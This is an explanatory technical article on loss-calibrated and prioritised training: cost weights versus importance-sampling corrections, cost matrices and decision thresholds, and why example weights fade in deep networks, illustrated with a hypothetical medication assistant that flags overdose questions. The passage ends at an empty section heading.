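# Loss-calibrated and prioritised training: weighting examples by the cost of errors rather than by frequency

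## How ordinary training divides its effort among examples

Loss-calibrated and prioritised training are families of machine-learning methods that make a model learn more from some examples than from others. Ordinary training gives every example in a data set the same weight, so a situation that makes up a thousandth of the data has roughly a thousandth of the influence on what the model learns. Equal weighting makes sense when all mistakes are about equally serious, but much less so for a model that answers questions about medicines or steers a vehicle, where the rare case is often the one in which a mistake does lasting harm. Some of these methods multiply the penalty for a serious mistake, and others draw certain examples more often. The two approaches can have the same effect or quite different ones, depending on a single multiplier.

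### Average loss and the gradient update

A neural network contains adjustable numbers, its parameters (θ for short). For each training example, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. As Katharopoulos and Fleuret set out in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all N examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\theta)$$

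Training changes the parameters in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L_i$ is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss on example i fastest, so each update moves them a short way in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent draws one example, or a small batch, at random and treats its gradient as a noisy estimate of the average over all N examples, which would take too long to compute before every step.

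Suppose a company trains a model to answer patients' questions about their medication, using 100,000 examples, of which 100 concern possible overdoses. On some agreed scale of severity, a routine error, such as a muddled answer about taking a tablet with food, scores 1, and an error on an overdose question scores 1,000. If every example has the same loss, as is roughly true at the start of training, the overdose examples supply 0.1% of the training signal. The severity of the errors doesn't affect this share. With random batches of 64 examples, about 94% of batches contain no overdose case.

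The 0.1% figure is only a rough guide to the overdose examples' influence. Overdose questions share drug names and units with routine ones, so some of what the model learns from the other 99,900 examples carries over. Ordinary training also puts more of its effort into rare cases later on, because their share of the loss grows as the routine loss falls. Once the routine loss has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, overdose cases that have not improved supply about 1% of the total loss.

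How late a model learns rare words depends on the model. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a model that predicts the next word from the current word alone, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the model's predictions after word i by $1-\eta\pi_i$, where η is the step size and $\pi_i$ is the word's frequency. In ordinary text, the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). If the step size is one over the frequency of the most common word, the factor for the kth most common word is $1-1/k$. Halving the error then takes 7 steps for the tenth most common word and about 700 for the thousandth.

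Part of that delay comes from the optimiser. Kunstner and Bach also study sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount however small its gradient, as a stand-in for Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses. On Zipf-like data, the number of steps sign descent needs grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, while the number plain gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. A better optimiser can therefore narrow the gap between common and rare cases, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous rare cases from harmless ones.

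*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows the same staging in a small real network trained on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Under the ordinary average loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare by step 150, but it told the two rare digits apart only at step 183. When the loss weights were inversely proportional to class frequency, it learned all these distinctions together, by about step 70. In the paper's simplified model of this effect, learning time varies with the inverse square root of class size. With an imbalance like the medication assistant's, the rare cases would then take about thirty times as long to learn as the common ones, if a result for four digit classes of two sizes carries over that far.

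The evidence for large language models is less direct. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) points out that vectors for frequent words receive more updates under the usual training loss. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that every base model it tested assigned lower likelihood to grammatical sentences as their words became rarer. But rare words should be less likely, so this result mainly shows how closely the models track frequency, and is weak evidence that they handle rare material badly.

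### Frequency, stakes, current error and reducible error

Four properties of an example are easy to confuse. Its frequency is how often inputs of its kind occur in the data. Its stakes are how much harm an error on it would do, regardless of frequency. Its current error is the model's present loss on it, and its reducible error is the part of that loss that more training could remove. Frequency affects ordinary training through the number of terms in the average, and current error affects it through the size of the gradient. Stakes affect it only if someone explicitly includes them.

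In the medication assistant, the four can differ for the same example. The model may already answer the standard paracetamol-overdose question correctly, so there is little left to learn even though the stakes are enormous. A question about a discontinued brand name may produce a large error that training would easily fix, but leaving it unfixed would harm hardly anyone. When a smudged dose in a record could be 10 or 100 milligrams, the stakes and current error are both high, but the model cannot learn which number the doctor wrote, however often the example is repeated.

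Mislabelled examples are common enough that training hardest on whatever the model gets most wrong can work badly. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) gave 10% of training examples random labels and compared which examples different selection rules picked. Rules that favoured a high loss or a large gradient picked far more of the corrupted examples than random choice did. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, selecting by high loss under this noise led to 28% accuracy, compared with 85% for random choice. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) describes the same pattern with 20% of labels wrong. The loss on the mislabelled examples stays high, so loss-driven rules keep selecting them.

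Mindermann and colleagues' own rule estimates reducible error by subtracting a second model's loss on an example from the current model's loss. The second model is often much smaller and is trained on separate held-out data. If it also predicts the example badly, the example is probably noise, or at least not something that other data would help to predict. This rule reached 91% in the same noisy test.

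But the rule aims to reduce the average loss on held-out data, which again weights situations by how often they occur rather than by their stakes. In a version of CIFAR-100 where 20 of the 100 classes supplied 80% of the data, it chose somewhat fewer examples from the rare classes than random choice did. That suits Mindermann and colleagues' goal of faster training on plentiful web data, but the same rule, applied unchanged to the medication assistant, could pass over the overdose cases. As a partial fix, they suggest choosing held-out data that reflects what the model ought to be good at.

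### Cost weights and correction weights

The direct way to bring stakes in is to multiply each example's loss by a cost weight $c_i$, so that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

If overdose cases have a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, and the loss per example before weighting is equal as before, the 100 overdose cases contribute 100,000 units and the 99,900 routine cases contribute 99,900, so the overdose cases now supply about 50% of the total loss. This changes the objective, and in general different parameters minimise it. Where the model cannot get everything right, it will now tend to accept errors on many routine cases to avoid an error on one overdose case.

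Drawing the dangerous examples more often looks like another way of doing this, but it may leave the objective exactly where it was. Suppose the training program draws example i with probability P(i), which must be above zero for every example, and multiplies its gradient by 1/(N P(i)). The expected update is then proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(i)\,\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\,\nabla L_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L_i$$

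P(i) cancels, leaving the average gradient under uniform sampling. This is the basic identity of importance sampling, which Katharopoulos and Fleuret use to speed up training. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) writes the multiplier as the uniform probability divided by the actual one, which is equivalent. This kind of multiplier, a correction weight, looks like a cost weight in code but has the opposite effect, because it cancels an emphasis that the sampling introduced.

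If the program leaves out the correction, the emphasis stays. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, prove that any loss on non-uniformly drawn data has the same expected gradient as some other loss on uniformly drawn data. For instance, drawing examples in proportion to the size of their error, rather than by rarity, and using the absolute error as the loss gives the same expected gradient direction as uniform sampling with the squared error. Under uniform sampling, the absolute error leads a model to the median of its targets and the squared error leads it to the mean, so the sampling scheme can change what the model estimates even when the loss stays the same.

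An example's weight in the objective is its probability of being drawn times its multiplier. The following figures apply this to the medication assistant, again with equal loss per example. "Half and half" means that, on average, half the draws are overdose cases.

| Sampling | Multiplier, overdose | Multiplier, routine | Overdose share of expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
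| Uniform, cost weights | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| Half and half, correction weights | 0.002 | about 2 | 0.1% |
| Half and half, no multiplier | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Half and half, cost and correction weights | 2 | about 2 | 50% |

If an engineer oversamples overdose cases and leaves the correction weights on, the model trains on those cases more often, but its training objective doesn't change.

Uneven sampling can still help when a correction keeps the expected update the same, because it can make the update much less noisy. Katharopoulos and Fleuret write the expected progress of one step as the progress that the full average gradient would make, minus a term proportional to the variance of the gradient estimate. That variance is lowest when each example's sampling probability is proportional to the length of its gradient. Computing those lengths exactly takes too long, so they use an upper bound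 that is quick to compute. For a fixed amount of computing time, they report test errors 5% to 17% lower in relative terms than with uniform sampling.

Uneven sampling helps when it matches the objective, and the effect can be large when costs are extreme, as with the medication assistant. Uniform sampling with cost weights produces mostly ordinary steps, but about one draw in a thousand produces a step a thousand times as large. Half-and-half sampling with both kinds of weight has the same expected update, but its steps are nearly equal in size. If all the unweighted gradients have the same length, this reduces the mean squared step size about 250-fold. Without cost weights, half-and-half sampling roughly doubles the mean squared step size compared with plain uniform sampling, because half the draws go to cases that then count for almost nothing.

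### When a changed objective makes no difference

The distinction between objective and speed is exact for the expected update but less clear for the finished model. If some setting of the parameters brings the loss on every example to zero, that setting minimises the weighted average loss for any positive weights. Large networks often come close to zero loss on their training data.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much the weights affect deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". After enough passes through the data, the effect had faded, and for most ratios the result was indistinguishable from unweighted training. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to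 recognise paraphrases. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. This remedy is awkward because the strength of the penalty then partly determines how heavily an overdose counts in training. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's simplified model, weighted and unweighted training also reach the same end state and differ only in the order of learning.

So in a network that fits every example and trains for long enough, a cost weight can end up changing only how fast the network learns. Many training runs don't meet those conditions. Mindermann and colleagues note that web-scale data is often plentiful enough for training to finish within a single pass. A model that sees most examples only once will still have errors to trade off against each other. Speed also matters more in such runs, because training may end before the model learns what it is slow to learn. In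 the digits example, a run that stopped at step 100 would have learnt to separate the two rare classes only if it used the weights.

### Older roots

The idea of training classifiers to account for the different penalties their mistakes carry, known as cost-sensitive classification, is older than deep learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how to change the proportion of negative examples so that a standard two-class learner makes the best decisions for given penalties. It also argues that, for some standard learners, rebalancing has little effect on the resulting classifier. Byrd and Lipton later gave a similar warning.

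Bayesian decision theory starts from uncertainty instead. The posterior is the probability distribution over unknowns, such as a model's parameters, after seeing the data. Utility measures how good the outcome of a decision is, given the truth, and cost measures how bad it is. The best decision has the highest expected utility, or equivalently the lowest expected cost. If an overdose has a cost of 1,000, a 1% chance of one adds 10 to the expected cost of a reassuring answer. In principle, the posterior does not depend on the costs. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, observe that this separation breaks down when the posterior is only approximate. Loss-calibrated inference starts from this observation.

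Prioritised sampling comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by taking actions and receiving numerical rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the goal as a rule for choosing actions that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Many agents learn a value V(s) for each situation s, an estimate of the reward still to come. One step later the agent has the reward r it just received and the value of the new situation s′, which together make a better-informed estimate. The gap between this and the old value is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

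$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where γ, usually a little below 1, discounts later rewards. Agents often keep past steps in a replay buffer and draw training examples from it. If the draws are uniform, common experiences come back in proportion to how often they happened, and the medication assistant's problem returns in a new setting.

In *Prioritized Sweeping*, Moore and Atkeson (1993) proposed a way to use computation more selectively. Their agent records which situations have led to which. When the value of one changes, the algorithm gives each of its predecessors a priority equal to the size of the change times the probability of the transition between them, and next updates the predecessor with the highest priority. In Moore and Atkeson's conference paper, *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in a maze of 4,528 positions needed 59,000 observations before 98% of its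 decisions were optimal, compared with 245,000 for the best rival method. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) later applied the idea to the replay buffer in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, using the TD error as the priority.

Prioritised sweeping changes the order of the updates but not the equations they solve. It ranks states by how much their value estimates are about to change. When the agent first discovers a disaster, the states that lead to it therefore move up the queue, though by less if the path to it is improbable. Once the disaster's estimated value stops changing, it adds nothing to their priority, however bad it is.

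## Putting costs on errors and applying them as training weights or decision thresholds

Neither the average loss nor a priority based on prediction error measures harm, so someone has to supply a measure. This is usually a cost matrix, a table with a row for each action the system can take and a column for each possible truth. Its numbers can be used as weights during training or to set a threshold on the model's predicted probabilities afterwards. In theory both methods lead to the same decisions, but in deep networks they often don't, and thresholds have worked better so far.

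### Writing a cost matrix

Suppose the medication assistant has a first stage that either passes a question on for a normal answer or sends the patient to emergency help. On the severity scale used earlier, its cost matrix could be:

| | Routine question | Overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 0 | 1,000 |
| Send to emergency help | 1 | 0 |

Sending a routine patient to emergency help is a false positive, with cost $c_{FP}=1$. Answering an overdose question as if it were routine is a false negative, with cost $c_{FN}=1000$. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) requires the wrong action to cost more than the right one in each column of the cost matrix, where a column represents one true class. If one column breaks this rule, one action is at least as good as the other whatever the true class, so the best policy is always to take that action.

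The entries must also be measured from the same baseline, which is easier to get wrong. A well-known data set of German loan applicants comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for correct decisions. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The bank loses 4 units if it has one customer for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome, and gains 4 if it has four customers who all borrow and repay. The total costs in these two cases should therefore differ by 8, but the matrix gives 6 and 0.

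The slip doesn't change the decision on any single applicant, which depends only on the difference between the entries in each column. Under either accounting, the bank should refuse once the chance of default passes one in six. The slip does distort the total, and therefore any comparison between groups of applicants with different default rates. The matrix is still in use. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a popular software library, takes its five-to-one ratio from the same data.

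Error costs are easiest to set when they can be measured in money. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%. The bank can use the same fraud model for both payments, since the amount affects only the decision.

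Where no ledger exists, Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, derive a cost for each example from annotators' votes, from a confidence rating or from the distance to a cut-off. For votes, the cost is the size of

$$\Delta = \log\frac{n_{\text{yes}}+1}{n_{\text{no}}+1}$$

If ten annotators all call a comment toxic, misclassifying it has a cost of about 2.4. If they split six to four, the cost is about 0.34. For a diagnosis of high blood pressure, the cost of an error is the difference between the patient's reading and the diagnostic limit of 130.

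Weighting errors by these costs can considerably change how good a model looks. One classifier of toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3%, but its errors made up only 1.8% of the total possible cost, because most of them were on comments that divided the annotators. However, agreement measures how clear-cut a case is, not how serious an error would be. Ten annotators can agree as firmly about a mild insult as about a death threat. For the medication assistant, the figure of 1,000 would have to come from people who know the effects of overdoses.

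### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a question concerns an overdose. Sending the patient to emergency help has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and answering normally has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Emergency help is the better choice when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

With costs of 1 and 1,000, the threshold is 1/1001, or just under 0.1%, so the system should act as if there were an overdose even when a routine question is hundreds of times more likely. *From Data to Decision* (2025) applies the same formula to failures in optical networks, where missing a fault costs more than a false alarm.

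In the example data, 0.1% of questions concern overdoses, which is just above the threshold. A model that had learned only this overall rate would therefore send everyone to emergency help, at a total cost of 99,900 for the 100,000 questions, compared with 100,000 for answering everyone normally. The threshold alone saves almost nothing, so any real saving has to come from the model's ability to distinguish overdose questions from the rest.

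Setting the cost of a missed overdose too low does more harm per patient than setting it too high by the same factor. Suppose the true cost is 100 and the designers enter 1,000. The system will then refer patients with an overdose probability between 0.1% and 1% when it should answer them, and each such referral wastes at most 0.9 units. If the true cost is 1,000 and the designers enter 100, the system will answer these patients normally when it should refer them, with an avoidable expected cost of up to 9 units each. Setting the cost too high may still do more harm overall. If half of all patients fall in that band, emergency staff will receive tens of thousands of needless referrals and may stop taking them seriously, a cost that the matrix leaves out.

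Extreme entries also require accurate probabilities at levels too low for the data to verify. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 10 of every 10,000 questions it scores at 0.1% should turn out to be overdoses, give or take 3, so even this level is hard to check. An entry of 1,000,000 would put the threshold at one in a million, and no data set with 100 overdoses could show whether the model's probabilities are accurate there.

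The probabilities must also reflect the base rate among the people the system will serve. If the assistant moves to a poison helpline where 5% of callers have taken an overdose, the odds of an overdose rise about 53-fold for every question, as long as overdose questions and routine questions each look the same as before. Elkan proves the general formula for this adjustment, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines it with error costs for medical classifiers. The system converts each score to the new base rate and then compares it with the cost threshold.

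With more than two actions there is no single threshold, so the system picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the assistant can also ask a clarifying question, which costs 0.1 for a routine patient and 50 for an overdose patient, whose treatment it delays. Asking is then the best action when the probability of an overdose is between about 0.01% and 1.8%. At the old threshold, asking has an expected cost of 0.15, while answering normally and sending the patient to emergency help each cost about 1.

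### The cost-proportionate theorem

Most classifiers choose whichever class has a probability above 50%. A designer can keep this cut-off and shift the probabilities instead. Elkan proves that multiplying the weight or number of routine examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$ makes a 50% cut-off act like a threshold of p\* on the true probability. For p\* = 1/1001 the factor is 1/1000, which is equivalent to giving overdose cases a cost weight of 1,000.

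Applying the full cost ratio to both the training weights and the decision threshold counts the costs twice. A model trained with a weight of 1,000 on overdoses already inflates the odds of an overdose a thousandfold. If the system then applies a threshold of 1/1001 to the model's output, it will send patients to emergency help once the true probability of an overdose reaches about one in a million.

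Elkan's formula covers two classes with one cost each. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting* (2003), Zadrozny, Langford and Abe allow every example to have its own cost. Let each example consist of an input x, a correct answer y and a cost c for getting it wrong, and let D be the distribution of such examples. Now define a new distribution that contains each example in proportion to its cost:

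$$\hat D(x,y,c) = \frac{c}{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}\,D(x,y,c)$$

For any classifier h, the theorem relates its expected cost on the original data to its plain error rate on the new data:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[c\cdot \mathbf 1\{h(x)\neq y\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_D[c]\cdot P_{\hat D}\big(h(x)\neq y\big)$$

Here $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. To prove the theorem, write out the error rate under the new distribution and substitute the definition:

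$$P_{\hat D}\big(h(x)\neq y\big) = \sum \frac{c}{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}\,D(x,y,c)\,\mathbf 1\{h(x)\neq y\} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D\big[c\cdot \mathbf 1\{h(x)\neq y\}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}$$

Multiplying both sides by $\mathbb{E}_D[c]$ gives the result. The average cost $\mathbb{E}_D[c]$ is the same for every classifier, so the one that makes the fewest errors on the resampled data also has the lowest expected cost on the original data. Any learning method that minimises the number of errors can therefore minimise costs without changes to its code.

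The theorem concerns whole distributions, though, and a training set is a finite sample. Weighting and resampling then run into different practical problems. Statisticians measure the noise that unequal weights add with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

For the medication data, this comes to about 400. Half of the weighted total comes from only 100 overdose examples, so the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over 400 examples. The model still learns drug names and units from the routine questions, but the estimate of the weighted loss, which training tries to reduce, depends heavily on which 100 overdose examples the company happened to collect.

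Resampling shows the same scarcity. In 100,000 draws from the new distribution, about 50,000 are overdose cases, so each one appears about 500 times. About 61% of the routine examples never appear. The repeats add no new information, and a large network can memorise the wording of questions it sees so often. Keeping each example with a probability of its cost divided by 1,000 avoids repeats, but leaves the 100 overdose cases and only about 100 routine ones.

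The table shows how these quantities change with the cost of a missed overdose, when a needless referral costs 1.

| Cost of a missed overdose | Threshold | Overdose share of weighted data | Effective sample size | Appearances per overdose case in 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1% | 92,600 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9% | 11,000 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 400 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 91% | 120 | 909 |

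An exaggerated entry therefore does more harm as a weight than as a threshold. Entering 1,000 instead of 100 wasted at most 0.9 units per patient in the threshold calculation, and the designers could correct it by changing one number. As a weight, the same mistake removes 96% of the effective sample, and correcting it requires retraining. A larger weight also increases the effect of labelling mistakes, since 100 routine questions wrongly marked as overdoses would count as much as all the real overdoses.

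### How the effect of weights fades in deep networks

The theorem also assumes that the learner will find the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Byrd and Lipton's results cast doubt on this for deep networks, where the effect of the weights faded almost completely. For each weight, they took a vote over networks trained from nine random starts, and on a typical test image 82% of the weights gave the same answer. Networks that differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time. Mislabelling 5% of the training images didn't restore the effect, as long as the networks could still fit the wrong labels.

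Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this result theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, illustrate it with a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate. Under the usual losses, gradient descent moves gradually towards the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times, and this doesn't move the boundary because the copies are all at the same point.

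By this argument, the effect of oversampling by repetition should fade just as the effect of weighting does. Deleting examples is different because it can remove the points that determine the decision boundary. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, deleting part of one class lastingly changed how often networks predicted that class, and weighting did not cancel the change.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Let z be the classifier's score in favour of the correct answer. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, behaves like $e^{-z}$ when z is large, and

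$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 1,000 thus has the same effect on the loss as lowering the score by a fixed 6.9 points, which matters less as training raises the scores. If the loss instead behaves like 1/z, then w/z equals 1/(z/w), and the weight keeps its proportional effect however large z becomes.

In experiments on neural networks, weighted losses of this second type beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. But their weights no longer equal how much each error should count, so a designer who wanted an overdose to count a thousand times as much could not simply enter 1,000. In Wang and colleagues' main theorem, where one class outnumbers the other by τ to 1 in training and both are equally common in testing, the suitable weight is about τ³, or roughly a billion for the medication data.

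Regularisation is also an unreliable remedy. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters partly restored the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, confirmed that the effect fades, but found that the penalty failed to restore it when the classes were unequal in size, which is when people most often want weights.

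Weights do better when training cannot fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study last-layer retraining, in which engineers freeze a large network and retrain only its final layer on new data. Their aim is equal error rates in a common and a rare class, rather than lowest cost. With d inputs to the last layer, n examples and a rare class that makes up a share $\pi_+$ of the data, they derive the best weight for a simplified model with a squared loss:

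$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{d}{n}$$

where $\pi_-$ is the common class's share. If a fifth of the examples are rare and δ is 0.2, the best weight is 7, although the common class is only 4 times as large. The formula works only when δ is below $2\pi_+$, which means that the layer must have fewer inputs than twice the number of rare examples. With 100 overdose cases, the limit is 200 inputs, and the last layer of a modern language model has thousands. Beyond the limit, no finite weight equalises the two error rates in this model.

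### Weights in language-model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised data set, usually ends long before the effect of example weights fades. Byrd and Lipton note that people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, while their most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to settle. Recent experiments suggest that weights do affect fine-tuned models, but often not in the intended way.

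*Baszta* (2026) compares two versions of a classifier that sorts harmful Polish text into categories. The versions differed only in whether rarer categories received larger weights in training. On validation data from the same source as the training data, the weights raised the average score across categories slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914. On data from elsewhere, they lowered it from 0.699 to 0.656. The two most heavily weighted categories, crime and self-harm, improved on the outside data (crime from 0.965 to 0.984), but hate speech fell from 0.575 to 0.439 and sexual content from 0.606 to 0.462. The probabilities also became less accurate, with the average calibration error rising from 0.092 to 0.133.

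Weights are meant to trade accuracy on less serious errors for accuracy on worse ones, so losing some accuracy on hate speech might be acceptable if a missed self-harm message is far worse than a missed insult. But the self-harm score rose only from 0.820 to 0.824, a small gain for such large losses elsewhere. The developers would have missed the problem if they had looked only at validation data.

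*LaSeR* (2025) trains a language model with 7 billion parameters to judge whether its own answers are correct. Without class weights, the judgements were biased towards whichever verdict was more common in training. Weighting the two verdicts by class evened out performance while reasoning accuracy stayed high.

Kang and Mussmann found no consistent benefit from using their per-example costs in training on comments, images and health records. They tried weighting the loss, drawing costly examples more often, keeping only the costliest 30%, 50% or 70%, and training models to predict the cost itself. This result is less discouraging for the medication assistant because its costly examples are rare in its training data, whereas those in the study were clear-cut cases that models mostly got right already.

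Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, point to a different limit of weighting. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often each declined to answer unanswerable questions. For each model they estimated which training examples most affected this behaviour, then doubled the weight of the chosen 2.5% of examples or deleted those examples. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what was intended, and other weights gave no consistent pattern. When they kept the same questions but replaced the answers with refusals, the models declined much more often. A weight only strengthens what an example already teaches, so if the company's 100 overdose answers are vague, a weight of 1,000 will teach the assistant to be vague.

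Training a language model also requires deciding which words to weight. A safety model may write several hundred words of reasoning before a one-word verdict. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over all tokens, the words and word pieces that the model produces one at a time, so the reasoning can outweigh the verdict in the loss, as *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) points out. With 300 tokens of reasoning and one of verdict, the verdict supplies about 0.3% of the example's loss if all tokens have equal loss. A cost weight on the whole example leaves that share unchanged, so the framework weights the parts of the output separately. *SafeVision* (2025), which trains a model to screen images, found that extra weight on the critical token improved performance up to a point, after which the model neglected the rest of the target text and got worse.

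These experiments all set their weights by class size, clarity, estimated influence or position in the text, rather than by harm. They therefore show how weights behave in fine-tuning, but don't test the thousandfold difference in stakes in the medication example.

### Weighted training compared with later adjustment

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, ran the most direct comparison between the two routes. In weighted training, the loss includes the costs from the start. In the alternative, which they call ex post weighting, the model trains with the ordinary loss, and its probabilities $q_y$ for each class y are then converted by formula:

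$$p_y = \frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_{k} w_k\,q_k}$$

If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 1% and pneumonia has a weight of 99, the converted probability is 50%. If the original probabilities are right, the converted ones minimise the weighted loss. Autor and colleagues compared this conversion with training on the weighted loss. They scored both using the weighted loss, which should have favoured the models trained on it.

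They trained a 121-layer image network for 40 passes on 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single diagnosis or none, and fine-tuned a vision transformer on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In six of the seven comparisons, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. In the seventh, the weights for the X-ray diagnoses were inversely proportional to their frequency. Autor and colleagues scaled the weights so that the expected loss before learning was the same under both routes, and repeated the training five times. The figures below are averages over the five runs, taken at each run's best point on the test data. Classification utility is a weighted score for correct final classifications, so higher is better.

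| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post weighting | Reduction | Classification utility, weighted training | Classification utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
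| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All diagnoses, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ordinary training followed by conversion had a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven comparisons, and its worst run beat the best weighted run in every case except infiltration. The effect on final decisions was smaller, with utility rising by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Without the conversion, ordinary training had a higher weighted loss than weighted training, so the result does not support ignoring costs altogether.

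Autor and colleagues, who are economists, explain the result in terms of incentives. A loss function affects both what a model outputs at a given level of ability to distinguish images and how much improving that ability lowers the loss. Under a 99-to-1 weight, the best output for an X-ray with a 20% chance of pneumonia is 96%, and for one with an 80% chance it is 99.7%. Since the outputs barely differ, learning to distinguish the two X-rays hardly lowers the loss, so gradient descent provides only a weak training signal for it.

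The paper acknowledges that the argument is weaker at low probabilities. Its two-class formula can be used to calculate how much the loss falls when a model learns to separate cases with slightly different probabilities. With weights of 99 to 1, scaled to the same total as in ordinary training, this reduction is almost twice the ordinary one near zero, equal to it at 1%, and about 4% of it at 50%. The decision threshold for these costs is also 1%, so weighting strengthens the incentive to distinguish between cases below the threshold and weakens it above. For a rare danger such as an overdose, most questions fall in the low range, where the incentive argument gives little reason to expect harm from weights.

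Noise may also be part of the explanation. Only about 0.3% of the training images, some 190 X-rays, show pneumonia, and giving these a weight of 99 cuts the effective sample size from about 64,000 to about 3,500. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation, arguing that it would also imply that unweighted models do better without conversion. But unconverted probabilities don't reflect the costs, so they could score worse on a weighted measure even if unweighted training were less noisy. The experiments don't separate the effect of poor incentives from that of extra noise.

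The size of the advantage probably depends on the number of classes. Earlier work by three of the four economists, on a choice between pneumonia and no pneumonia, found a statistically significant but practically small difference. Autor and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and others, which concluded that taking error costs into account at all matters more than whether this is done during training or at classification. The medication assistant's first stage makes a two-way choice, so weighted training might do it little harm, though these results don't suggest it would help.

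### Choosing weights, thresholds or both

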